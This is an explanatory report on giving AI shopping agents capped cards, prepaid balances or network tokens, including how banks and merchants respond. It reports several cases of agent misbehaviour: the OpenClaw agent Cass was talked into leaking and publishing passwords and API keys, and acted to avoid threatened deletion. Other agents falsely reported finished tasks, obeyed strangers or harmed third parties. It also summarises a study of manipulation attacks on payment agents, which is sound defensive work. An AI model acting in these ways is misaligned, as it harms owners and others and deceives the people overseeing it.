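Cards on Stripe's standard programme draw on a balance that the company loads in advance. That balance caps total spending, even when the company adds cards or monthly limits reset. Suppose the company loads 1,000 dollars and keeps the same limits on each card. The table compares this with the same card limits on an account holding far more money.

| What happens | Total spent from a large balance | Total spent from a 1,000-dollar balance |
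| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels capture 115 dollars for each of ten 100-dollar authorisations | 1,150 | 1,150, leaving the balance at minus 150 |
| A merchant forces a 250-dollar charge after the agent has spent 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,250, leaving the balance at minus 250 |
| The agent spends the full limit on both sides of a month's end | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| The agent makes 24 rapid purchases before the limit takes effect | 2,400 | 1,000, if Stripe updates the balance at once |
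| The agent spends the full limit on 25 cards | 25,000 | 1,000 |

A prepaid balance limits the agent's own spending well but protects less against merchants' later claims. When a merchant forces a charge, Stripe pays the merchant from the customer's balance, even if this takes the balance below zero, according to Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*. If the charge is wrong, the customer has to notice and dispute it, and bears the shortfall unless the dispute succeeds. sampoder writes that HCB can't block forced charges either, and that they are why some organisations on the platform have negative balances.

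The ceiling also holds only if the balance isn't refilled automatically. A business can schedule regular transfers into its Stripe balance, and an automatic transfer of 1,000 dollars a week would let the agent spend at least 4,000 dollars over four weeks. Stripe says it is also testing an option to let the balance go negative and collect the money afterwards, which would remove the prepaid ceiling.

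Loading money by hand is less convenient because a transfer can take a business day to arrive. An agent that runs out of money on a Friday afternoon may not be able to buy anything until Monday. That could be a serious problem for a travel agency with urgent bookings, but probably not for a company that buys office supplies.

### Account caps, alerts and disputes

An account-wide cap is the most useful addition to a card limit, because it applies however many cards the agent creates. Lithic sets default account limits of $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month, but doesn't offer them to customers who use its live approval service. If several agents share a weekly cap, one faulty agent can use it all up on Monday, and the others then can't buy anything.

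Alerts help with problems that develop slowly. Stripe suggests that a company add up approved charges and notify someone when a card reaches, for example, 80% of its monthly limit. On the 1,000-dollar card, the alert would come after 800 dollars of spending. An employee could then review the purchases and freeze the card if the agent had been booking the wrong hotels. If the agent made all its purchases within a minute, though, the employee would probably read the alert too late to stop any of them.

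Freezing a card also stops only new authorisations. Merchants can still capture the 800 dollars Stripe has already approved, or 920 dollars if every merchant is a hotel that adds 15%. Letting a card expire is even less reliable, because Stripe accepts recurring charges on expired cards. To end an agent's subscriptions, the company has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder.

Stripe also proposes letting agents scan past transactions for unusual charges and freeze cards on their own. The scan could catch an unfamiliar merchant or a price far above normal. An agent that misunderstood its task would probably misjudge its own purchases in the same way, so it makes more sense for a different agent or a person to review them.

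A company can recover money by disputing a charge. According to Stripe's *Issuing disputes*, it can dispute a charge that the merchant has captured but not an authorisation, and the process typically takes 30 to 90 days. If a hotel takes more than the authorised amount, the company can dispute the difference. Lithic also lists charges that follow a decline as grounds for an authorisation dispute.

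Stripe's guide for agents says that a dispute expires if the company doesn't submit it within 110 days, but its page on disputes gives shorter deadlines for authorisation problems, 65 days on Visa and 80 on Mastercard. An agent programmed to use the 110-day limit for these disputes would file some of them too late. The company also has only one chance to submit evidence, because Stripe doesn't allow additions after submission.

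A dispute is much less likely to help when the agent made the mistake. Visa and Mastercard define a fraudulent transaction as one in which the cardholder denies taking part. US credit card law generally limits a business cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but use is unauthorised only if the user had no authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A company that gave its agent a card and told it to book hotels would struggle to argue that a booking for the wrong month was unauthorised. If the hotel provided the room as advertised, the company probably has no other grounds for a dispute, and its best chance of recovering the money is the hotel's cancellation policy.

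### What companies report about use and losses

There is little independent evidence on how widely companies use these cards or how much they lose through them. Mercury says more than 300,000 entrepreneurs use its platform, but that figure covers all its customers, many of whom may never have created an agent card.

Ramp claims larger effects, saying that across 50,000 businesses, companies that used agents for expense management saw spending outside company policy fall by 62% over two years. PYMNTS presents this as an early sign that companies can let agents make routine purchases without new approval procedures, but the figure is for agents that check expenses and provides very little evidence of how well agents buy things. Ramp also sells the service, and PYMNTS mentions no comparison with similar businesses that didn't use it.

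Mastercard's expectations suggest that agent payments in general are still a small business. Its chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't expect the company's new system for recording agents' permissions to bring in much revenue in the next year, though he thought it could become a meaningful market within five years. Executives rarely play down a new product, so his short-term caution is fairly credible.

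HCB's account of forced charges and negative balances is the closest thing to first-hand evidence of losses above a card's limit. It gives no amounts and isn't specifically about agents, but it does show that the problem occurs on ordinary cards. An agent's card on the same system would have no special protection.

Finance chiefs seem more willing to take advice from AI than to let it move money. In a survey by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% said they would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to cash reserves or the timing of payments, but fewer than a third would let it reallocate budgets. The survey didn't cover cards with a fixed budget. Such a card might appeal to some of the doubters because a person still sets the agent's spending limit.

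## A capped card given to an open-source agent: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, introduced it in November 2025 and published its code for anyone to use or change. Its earlier names were Clawdbot and Moltbot. The owner connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT and sends it instructions through WhatsApp or another chat app. Sims writes in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that it can then browse the web, handle files and use the owner's email account. Bloomberg's *OpenClaw User Says AI Went Rogue, Highlighting Risks of Agents* adds that people have used it to clear inboxes, reserve restaurant tables and check in for flights.

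With OpenClaw, the agent's owner decides how it pays and what its card allows, decisions that Meta makes for Muse and Mercury makes for its agent cards. Sims reports that some owners have handed over their ordinary credit card details. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a friend of the writer plans a more cautious experiment, giving an agent named Samantha a preloaded card with a $100 limit.

The owner also has to secure the computer the agent runs on. Steinberger told Bloomberg early in 2026 that no setup is "perfectly secure" and that he meant the project for technically skilled people who understand the risks. At the time, he also described the software as unfinished.

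### Setting up a capped card

In February 2026, the consumer card company Privacy published a guide for OpenClaw users, *How to Safely Give OpenClaw (or Any AI Agent) Spending Power*. The owner must open an account, link a bank account or debit card, and provide personal information to verify their identity before they can create a card. They then set a spending limit and add the card number to OpenClaw's settings.

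This identity check tells Privacy who is responsible for the card, but it doesn't tell a shop who is using it.

Privacy offers four types of card, which differ mainly in where they work:

| Card type | Where it works | What Privacy suggests it for | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-use | Anywhere, for one purchase | A domain name, or trying a new service | The agent spends it on the wrong thing |
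| Merchant-locked | Only at the first merchant where the agent uses it | Model bills and repeat orders | The agent uses it first at the wrong shop |
| Category-locked | Merchants of one type, such as food, travel or entertainment | Booking travel without buying anything else | The agent books the wrong trip |
| Everywhere | Many merchants | Buying from several shops under one limit | The agent buys from a shop the owner wouldn't trust |

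The merchant-locked card is probably the safest of these for repeat orders, but it locks to the first merchant where it is used. If the agent first buys from a fake shop, the card will then work only there. Owners can avoid this by making the first purchase themselves and giving the agent the card number afterwards.

OpenClaw stores the card number in files on the owner's computer, where add-ons written by strangers may be able to read it. Ferraro (2025), in *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, reports that security researchers found 386 malicious add-ons among roughly 3,000 in OpenClaw's marketplace, including some that could steal passwords. Ferraro works in marketing at Privacy, and the page is dated 2025 but describes events of February 2026. The risk is still a good reason to use a capped card, because a thief who copies the number of a card with $50 left can take only about $50. A merchant lock also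 makes the number useless at other shops.

As with Mercury's cards, an agent that controls a browser logged in to the card account could presumably raise its own limit. Running OpenClaw on a separate computer, which Sims recommends for general security, prevents this as long as the owner never logs in to Privacy there.

Privacy can alert the owner's phone to every approved or declined charge, and the owner should rely on these alerts more than on the agent's account of what it bought. "Agents of Chaos", a paper by researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere that had not yet been peer-reviewed, describes tests of OpenClaw agents on an isolated system with simulated personal data. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system showed otherwise, according to Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*. Muse similarly reported that a hotel payment had failed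 when the bank's record correctly showed that it had gone through.

### Hannah Fry's experiment with Cass

Hannah Fry, a University of Cambridge mathematician and television presenter, gave an OpenClaw agent a payment card to see what it would do. She released a video about the experiment in May. The blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) recommends the video as an introduction to AI agents, and Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) quotes it and describes the experiment in detail.

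Fry built the agent with Brendan Maginnis, who runs the software company Sourcery AI. They gave it email, social media accounts and the card, and about two weeks to show what it could do. When asked to choose a name, it picked Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and the team called it Cass.

Cass's shopping task was to buy 50 paperclips. It found a cheap offer, but websites' checks against automated visitors, including picture puzzles, blocked every attempt, de Boer reports in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*. Cass kept trying and ran up more than $100 in charges for the language model behind it. It bought no paperclips, and neither account mentions any other purchase.

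The shops' websites stopped Cass before the issuer had anything to approve or decline, so a higher limit would not have helped. Neither account says whether the card had a cap. If it did, the cap had no effect on the $100, which was charged for the model and not for paperclips.

Cass was much more successful at tasks that didn't need a checkout. Told to report a pothole in Greenwich, London, it found where to send complaints and submitted one. It then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her real name. Later it designed a mug and opened an online shop without being told how. When the team threatened to delete it unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m., it emailed a newspaper's technology editor and London's Science Museum, among others, but sold nothing.

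The most serious failure was a leak. Fry joined the team's WhatsApp group from another phone number under the name George. The team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with George, but Fry persuaded Cass to hand over usernames, passwords and API keys, which are codes that let software use a paid service at the account holder's expense. Cass then published them on a public website. De Boer describes the contact as a call and says Cass also disclosed entire chat histories. Neither account lists the card number among the things Cass disclosed.

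A leaked API key can cost more than a leaked card number. Someone who found Cass's keys could have used the services behind them at the expense of Fry's team, up to any limit each service set. Leaked passwords might have given access to accounts unrelated to the card.

Maginnis blamed the combination of access to private data, internet access and exposure to instructions from untrusted people. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer made the same criticism of OpenClaw to Bloomberg. A capped card changes none of these conditions.

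The test involved one agent, Cass, and was designed to provoke mistakes, so it can't show how often OpenClaw agents leak secrets. But "Agents of Chaos" also reports that OpenClaw agents obeyed people other than their owners and gave away sensitive information, which makes Cass's behavior seem less unusual.

### What a 50-dollar cap leaves open

Suppose an owner creates an everywhere card with a total limit of $50 and asks OpenClaw to keep a home office stocked with supplies. The figures are invented, but the card would allow every charge.

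The agent first orders a 24-dollar ink cartridge for the wrong model of printer. Privacy approves the charge because the card is valid and has enough left on it, and Privacy can't tell which printer the owner has. The owner may be able to return the cartridge, but that takes time and perhaps postage.

The agent then buys a pack of pens for 5 dollars. Pens are still on the owner's shopping list, so the agent keeps ordering them, and by morning it has bought four packs for 20 dollars. No single order looks odd. The total spent is now 44 dollars.

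*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the main challenges. It distinguishes limits on single transactions from rules that also account for earlier spending, such as a cumulative limit or a limit on how often the agent can pay. With only a single-transaction limit, each payment can be valid while the total exceeds what the owner meant to allow. The same is true of cards, so this owner, like the one booking the weekend trip, needs a total limit. That limit keeps spending to 50 dollars but would still let the agent spend all of it on pens.

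Next, the agent signs up for a service that prints address labels. The trial costs 1 dollar, which brings the card's total to 45. The terms then require 20 dollars a month for at least a year. When the service tries to collect the first 20 dollars, Privacy declines the charge because only 5 dollars remain. The owner then closes the card.

Closing the card stops the payments, but it doesn't cancel the contract. The service could still claim $240 for the year. Whether the owner has to pay depends on the terms and on local law, which may allow a cancellation period or may not treat the agent's click as the owner's agreement. Either way, the owner has to deal with the service directly, and it's better to cancel the contract before closing the card.

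To place these orders, the agent also gave three sellers the owner's name, home address and phone number. If one of the sellers is dishonest or careless, the owner can replace the card in a minute but can't replace the address. A spending limit doesn't reduce this risk, because a seller can collect the same details from a 1-dollar order as from a 1,000-dollar one.

Finally, the owner has to pay for the model. Privacy's guide mentions OpenClaw users who spent $223 in three days, $200 in one day when a task got stuck in a loop, and $3,600 in a month. If the home-office agent used the model as much as Cass did on the paperclips, the owner would owe another $100.

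The worst case is therefore 45 dollars on the card, 240 dollars claimed by the label service and 100 dollars for the model, or 385 dollars in all. The card did exactly what its issuer promised. (Merchants can also sometimes charge more than a card's limit, as they can with company cards, but nothing in this example depends on that.)

Privacy suggests putting a second capped card on the account that pays for the model. This works well if the owner buys credit in advance, because the agent stops when the credit runs out. If the provider bills after use, a declined card may just leave the owner owing money.

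Other harms don't involve a payment. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, told Bloomberg that after he gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, August 2026) describes a case in which an agent reportedly removed another person from a waiting list. No limit on the owner's card could have protected that person, who had no say in how the owner set up the agent.

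### Restricting who gets paid: APort Vault

A cap restricts how much an agent can pay. An owner can also restrict whom it pays, and there is some evidence on how well this works when people try to trick the agent. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested payment agents in a simulated bank under five levels of permission:

| Level | Whom the agent may pay | Largest payment | Further rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
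| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | None on recipients |
| 2 | Three approved recipients | $2,500 | None listed |
| 3 | One approved recipient | $500 | Daily cap |
| 4 | One approved recipient | $1,000 | Caps, an audit code and protection against duplicate payments |
| 5 | Nobody | None | The agent has no permission to pay |

The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to make an agent send money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attempts and replayed them against 14 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, from eight developers.

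Uchibeke compared two designs. In one, the bank carried out any transfer the model requested, so the model's judgement was the only protection. In the other, separate software checked each transfer against the agent's permissions and refused any that broke them. This software follows fixed rules and doesn't read the conversation, so nothing said there can get a forbidden transfer approved. A card issuer authorises payments in much the same way.

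At Levels 2 to 4, the models made an unpermitted transfer in 140 of 76,842 trials (0.18%) without the check and in none of 69,297 trials with it. At Level 5, they made payments in 5,362 of 22,320 trials (24%) without the check and in none with it. The agent's instructions at Level 5 told it to attempt transfers and said that a guard would intercept them, so the 24% figure doesn't measure how easily the models are fooled.

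The 140 failures came from only 24 of the contest's 790 sessions at these levels, and one session produced 67 of them. Counting by session is fairer to both designs. By that count, about 3% of sessions without the check led to an unpermitted transfer, and Uchibeke puts the upper bound on that rate with the check at 0.38%.

Five of the 14 models made no unpermitted transfers at Levels 2 to 4 even without the check. Uchibeke argues that choosing a good model is still not enough, because an attack that worked on one model mostly failed on the next, so a model's clean record against these attacks is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. That seems right, given how few sessions produced any failures.

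The check refused 187 transfers at Levels 2 to 4, 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden and only 13 because they exceeded a limit. A capped card that works at any merchant resembles Level 1, where any payment below the ceiling is permitted, while a merchant-locked card is closer to Level 3. If the owner's main worry is that someone will trick the agent into paying a stranger, these figures suggest that the merchant lock matters more than the exact cap.

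The check can't detect whether a permitted payment makes sense. It let payments through in 25,370 trials at Levels 2 to 4, all to approved recipients and all in response to people trying to abuse the agent. Some of these payments may have been proper under the agent's instructions, and Uchibeke didn't try to separate those from the rest. In the home-office example, buying the wrong ink cartridge would also be permitted, even on a card locked to the owner's usual supplier.

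Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, which is a reason for caution. The study used no real money. It also had no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would block a legitimate purchase. Uchibeke has published the data and scoring code, and the main result is based only on where the money went, not on anyone's opinion of the transcripts. An independent repeat of the test would still be useful, preferably with real cards.

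### When a small known loss is acceptable

Privacy, which sells capped cards, defends them as giving an agent "a budget, not a blank check". An owner who puts 50 dollars on a card knows roughly how much they could lose and can decide that the saved time is worth the risk. Approving each purchase, as Link requires, would catch some mistakes, but for cheap and frequent orders it would also take up much of the time the agent saves.

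Suppose the agent makes five purchases a month at 10 dollars each and wastes one in ten. The owner loses 5 dollars in an average month and 50 in the worst. If each purchase would have taken the owner five minutes, the agent saves 25 minutes a month, and many people would accept an average loss of 5 dollars for that.

The argument holds when a mistake could cost little more than the price of the item. Printer paper from the owner's usual supplier is a good example. The supplier already has the address, the order doesn't renew, and if the agent buys the wrong size, the owner can return the paper or use it for something else. Prepaid credit for a language model is another example, as long as the card is locked to the provider.

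A spending cap protects the owner less well when a cheap purchase has serious consequences. A 40-dollar train ticket for the wrong day is within a 50-dollar cap, but it might make the owner miss a job interview. The wrong medicine could do much more harm. A 1-dollar trial can turn into a year's contract. An order from an unfamiliar shop puts the owner's address at risk as well as the money.

Privacy's example of a purchase for a single-use card, a domain name, is a borderline case. The card blocks repeat charges, but a domain's owner normally wants to pay again because the registration lapses without renewal. A business that lost its web address because the card had closed would lose far more than the renewal fee.

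The time saved also has to be worth the cost of running the agent. If the model costs 10 dollars a month, the 25 minutes saved in the example cost 15 dollars instead of 5, which is perhaps still reasonable. If running the agent cost as much as Cass spent on 50 paperclips, those 25 minutes would cost more than 100 dollars, and the owner would do better to order the supplies by hand.

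## JPMorgan's block on agent purchases and the card networks' agent tokens

Privacy, Mercury and Stripe offer virtual cards that a customer can give to an agent, but the bank that issued the customer's ordinary credit card may not want an agent to use it. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, confirmed in October 2026 that it blocks outside agents from operating customers' accounts. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that the bank also stops agents from shopping with its customers' cards. Visa and Mastercard are promoting agent tokens, which are substitute card numbers tied to one agent and to the limits its user has set.

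### Account logins and card purchases

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, announced the account block on an earnings call on 13 October. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's banking credentials, such as a username and password. Customers can still let an agent read their balances through Plaid or a similar service, which shares bank data with apps at the customer's request. The Paypers reports that the agent can't send money or pay bills, and that JPMorgan has set no date for allowing this.

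Other banks announced restrictions within days. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists Citigroup, which also forbids agents to log in, and the brokerage Charles Schwab, which blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. Royal Bank of Canada followed later in the month, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). Wells Fargo changed its terms instead of blocking agents outright. From 24 November, its customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

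The evidence for the block on card purchases is weaker. The Journal's 13 November report, republished by Mint as *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said JPMorgan had been blocking agents whose users had given them a card number. Agents were already paying with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup when customers allowed it.

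Those three banks also restrict agents' access to deposit accounts. An agent could buy a $300 suitcase with a customer's Citi card but couldn't log in to the customer's Citi account to pay the bill.

The Journal doesn't explain how JPMorgan recognises an agent at a shop's checkout. Executives at other large banks told the paper that spotting agents and shutting them off is difficult or impossible. JPMorgan could look for signs such as a browser running in a data centre or several purchases in quick succession, but this would probably miss some agents and block some purchases made by people.

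### JPMorgan's reasons

JPMorgan objects to agents accessing accounts mainly because customers have to share their passwords. "It is not secure," said chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*. According to National Law Review, an agent that logs in as the customer has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. A customer may want the agent only to check a balance, but the same login might let it transfer the money.

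Dimon also warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents. Many customers may use the same agent, so a single fault or successful trick could affect them all at once. Hong links the bank's concerns to a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records. The campaign is a reason for banks to improve their defences, but blocking customers' own agents wouldn't have stopped it.

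Liability is another concern. If an agent sends money to the wrong person, the customer may blame the bank, even though the bank only followed an instruction from a valid login. Under Chase's updated digital services agreement, effective from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does.

Little public evidence of harm has emerged so far. In October, Reuters and Axios reported that some agents had tried to do more than customers asked, but neither report confirmed any customer losses, according to Gulf News. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen rogue agents in its systems, though it blocks outside agents too.

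Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out of accounts. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could move the money somewhere that pays 3.3% or more. This could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate in National Law Review. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' funds to earn more interest. The security concerns may still be valid, but the bank would benefit from the block even if they weren't.

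These reasons apply much less to card purchases. A card number doesn't let an agent enter the customer's account or move their savings, and the issuer earns a fee when the customer buys something. The remaining risks are bad purchases and disputes over who pays for them. Some payment executives told the Journal they were already seeing more returns and more fraud from agents' purchases, including orders from fake shops that never deliver. They gave no figures, and agents still make few purchases.

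### The case for letting agents pay

Supporters of agent payments argue that banks should limit what an agent can do rather than refuse it altogether. ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) quotes Theo Wasserberg of Embat, a financial technology company. He says businesses have long let other people act on their bank accounts, with defined limits, a second approval for some payments and a record of who authorised what. He would give agents a similar mandate instead of the customer's password.

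In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. The assistants could analyse portfolios and place trades with the customer's approval, but they couldn't make payments or withdraw money. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has said his bank is working with AI companies to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to International Business Times' *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

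Michael Spelfogel, president of the card technology company Cardless, told the Journal that banks could slow agent spending for a year or two but couldn't stop it. His company is working on agent payments, so he has an interest in that prediction. Still, a customer whose agent can't use a Chase card can give it a Citi card instead. Chase then loses the purchase, and the block hasn't made the agent any more careful.

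### How a one-time card gets past the block

When an agent types a Chase card number into the suitcase shop's checkout, the shop's payment request goes to Chase, which can decline it. If the agent uses a one-time virtual card from Link, the request goes to that card's issuer. Just after the purchase goes through, Stripe charges $300 to the customer's Chase card.

Chase therefore handles a charge from Stripe rather than a shop purchase made by an unknown program. The bank could presumably decline Stripe's charges too, so the method works only as long as Chase allows it. Mint reports that some banks prefer Link to customers giving agents their real card numbers.

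Merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard about the cost of accepting the virtual card. It counts as a commercial card, and merchants pay higher fees on it, on average, than on the customer's own card.

The Journal doesn't give the rates, but each percentage point of difference costs the shop 3 dollars on a 300-dollar suitcase. For example, if the shop paid 1.8% on the customer's own card and 2.6% on the virtual one, the fee would rise from 5.40 dollars to 7.80. The extra 2.40 dollars would reduce a 15-dollar profit on the suitcase by 16%. The gap will vary with the customer's card.

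Some merchant executives say temporary cards also complicate returns. A shop normally refunds the card it charged, but a temporary card has already stopped working by then. Merchants also learn less about how their customers shop, which makes it harder to recommend other products.

Customers who care which card they use may not like the arrangement either. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 52% of consumers said they would want to choose the payment method when an agent arranges a $300 purchase. Link lets the customer choose which saved card Stripe charges, but the shop never deals with that card.

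### Merchants that refuse agents

Some merchants block agents before they can pay. Amazon blocked Muse in September, saying the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that Amazon also warns customers' continued use of an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use they have accepted.

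In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's shopping accounts and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly accessing customer accounts and ignoring requests to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a US computer-hacking law.

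The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that ban on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken the law. The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

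Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

The August ruling means that Perplexity probably didn't break a hacking law. It doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon can still try to keep them out by technical means. Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is that agents don't look at its advertising. Amazon clearly benefits when shoppers see ads, but a shop also has good reason to worry about software that stores its customers' passwords.

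An agent can't get past this kind of refusal with a higher cap or an agent token, so the customer has to place the order personally or buy from another shop.

Merchants differ on whether to allow AI agents. United Airlines said on 11 November that it would prevent personal AI assistants from accessing its systems to book tickets, and Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents. Walmart said it would let customers authorise agents and would distinguish the agents' purchases from the customers' own. PayPal, Shopify and Ticketmaster allow Muse access, according to PYMNTS.

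### How an agent token works

A shop that wants agents' business still has to tell them apart from fraudsters' software. Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026), all Mastercard executives, acknowledge in *Inside agentic commerce* that fraud systems can confuse the two and decline legitimate purchases. To address this problem, Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in 2025, which gives the agent a token tied to an individual user. Visa's counterpart is Intelligent Commerce, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Bots übernehmen Kreditkarten*.

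ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November, shows how such a payment works. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it first became available in dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Suppose a user's dot finds the 300-dollar suitcase:

1. The user has already enrolled by adding a card to the wallet, which takes place only once.
2. The dot prepares the order, and the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
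3. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The card network issues a token with its own number, expiry date and security code.
5. The dot pays with the token, and the 300 dollars go on the user's real card.

The shop can accept the token through its existing checkout, and neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card number. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy. The customer keeps the card's rewards. Because the charge goes to the customer's own card, the shop should avoid the commercial fee that comes with Link's virtual cards, though none of the companies has published a comparison.

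With some cards, Link also uses tokens from Visa and Mastercard, which can give the issuer more information than an ordinary card number. According to Mint, the tokens come with data about what the customer wants to buy, the most they are willing to spend and whether the agent is trusted. If the customer set a maximum of $300 and the shop asks for $380, the issuer has a reason to decline even if the card's credit limit is $10,000.

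OpenAI advertises its wallet as the first that lets agents pay without the user's card details, requires a security check for every purchase and preserves the card's rewards and protections. The claim depends on combining all three features, because Link already hid the card number and asked the owner to approve each purchase. The security check is probably the more important addition, because a fingerprint is better evidence than a tap on a screen that the right person approved the purchase. It doesn't show that they read the order carefully.

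OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance, within spending limits, categories or time periods that they set, instead of approving each one. This would make the token much more like the standing budget on a company card.

Even with a token, merchants' websites may block the agent, and their fraud systems may decline or cancel its purchases, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). OpenAI asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can verify their source. It is also working with fraud-prevention companies so that their software recognises these payments.

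The card's issuer also has to cooperate. JPMorgan has objected to the token technology that Stripe uses and has been slow to adopt it, according to the Journal's sources, who didn't explain the objection.

### A capped card compared with an agent token

A capped card limits the loss even if the issuer knows nothing about the agent, while a token helps the issuer and others involved in the payment identify which agent is buying and for whom.

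| | Capped card given to an agent | Agent token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the issuer knows about the buyer | The number is valid, but the owner, an agent or a thief could be using it | The payment comes from a particular agent acting for a particular user |
| What limits the spending | The cap on the card | The total the user approves, or limits set in advance |
| Evidence of what the user wanted | Usually only the cap and any restriction on merchants | A record of the purchase or limits that the user approved |
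| Who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing | Usually the user, unless the shop accepts a return | Still unsettled, and often the user |

A capped card is simpler for an owner who only wants to avoid losing more than 50 dollars, and it already works at many shops. The token is more useful for a 2,000-dollar purchase, where a cap high enough to allow the payment would also allow an expensive mistake. The token could also help a customer show that a disputed purchase differed from the one they approved.

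### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Banks distinguish between charges a customer never authorised and charges the customer regrets. Some plan to tell customers that letting an agent shop with a card is like lending the card to a relative or friend, Mint reports. If someone lends a cousin their card to buy a $300 suitcase and the cousin buys a $900 one, the bank may well regard the whole charge as authorised, and under this approach it would treat an agent's purchase the same way.

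Mastercard hasn't settled who should pay for an agent's mistake either. Reiskind and colleagues imagine a shopper who asks for blue pants and receives blue underwear because the agent used the British meaning of "pants". They ask whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the shopper should pay, and say Mastercard is developing standards with its partners.

Some companies offer to cover part of the risk. American Express promised in April to pay when agents make mistakes (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and some other problems. ChatGPT Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. A claim for a broken suitcase is therefore fairly easy to resolve, but a claim for an intact one in the wrong size is harder,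 especially if the customer approved the order without noticing.

Wells Fargo's terms and Chase's 2027 agreement put the risk of an agent's actions on the customer. Chase's agreement covers its digital services, so it may not apply to a card number that an agent types into a shop's website. Bank of America is still working out who would be liable for payments that AI authorises.

### The evidence gap and Google's Agent Payments Protocol

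Applying even a clear rule about who pays would require evidence of what the user told the agent to do. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

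An agent's purchase can go through despite an instruction not to buy, because the customer may have given the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier. That permission still works at checkout, and the shop can't check the instruction, which stays in the AI company's system.

Luitel proposes that the AI company turn each request into specific limits, which the user approves before the agent starts. The company would sign a record linking those limits to the user, the agent and the task. The agent would include a reference number with every request, and the retailer would check the limits before accepting an order. For the shirt, the record would specify "no purchase", so the retailer would reject the order. Each company would keep its part of the record in a form that makes later changes detectable.

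Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides some of this. It creates records that participants can use to examine a disputed payment, and these can show which limits the user approved and what information each participant received. It doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone can retrieve them. A customer might be able to prove that they set a $30 limit and still have no agreed way to get the money back.

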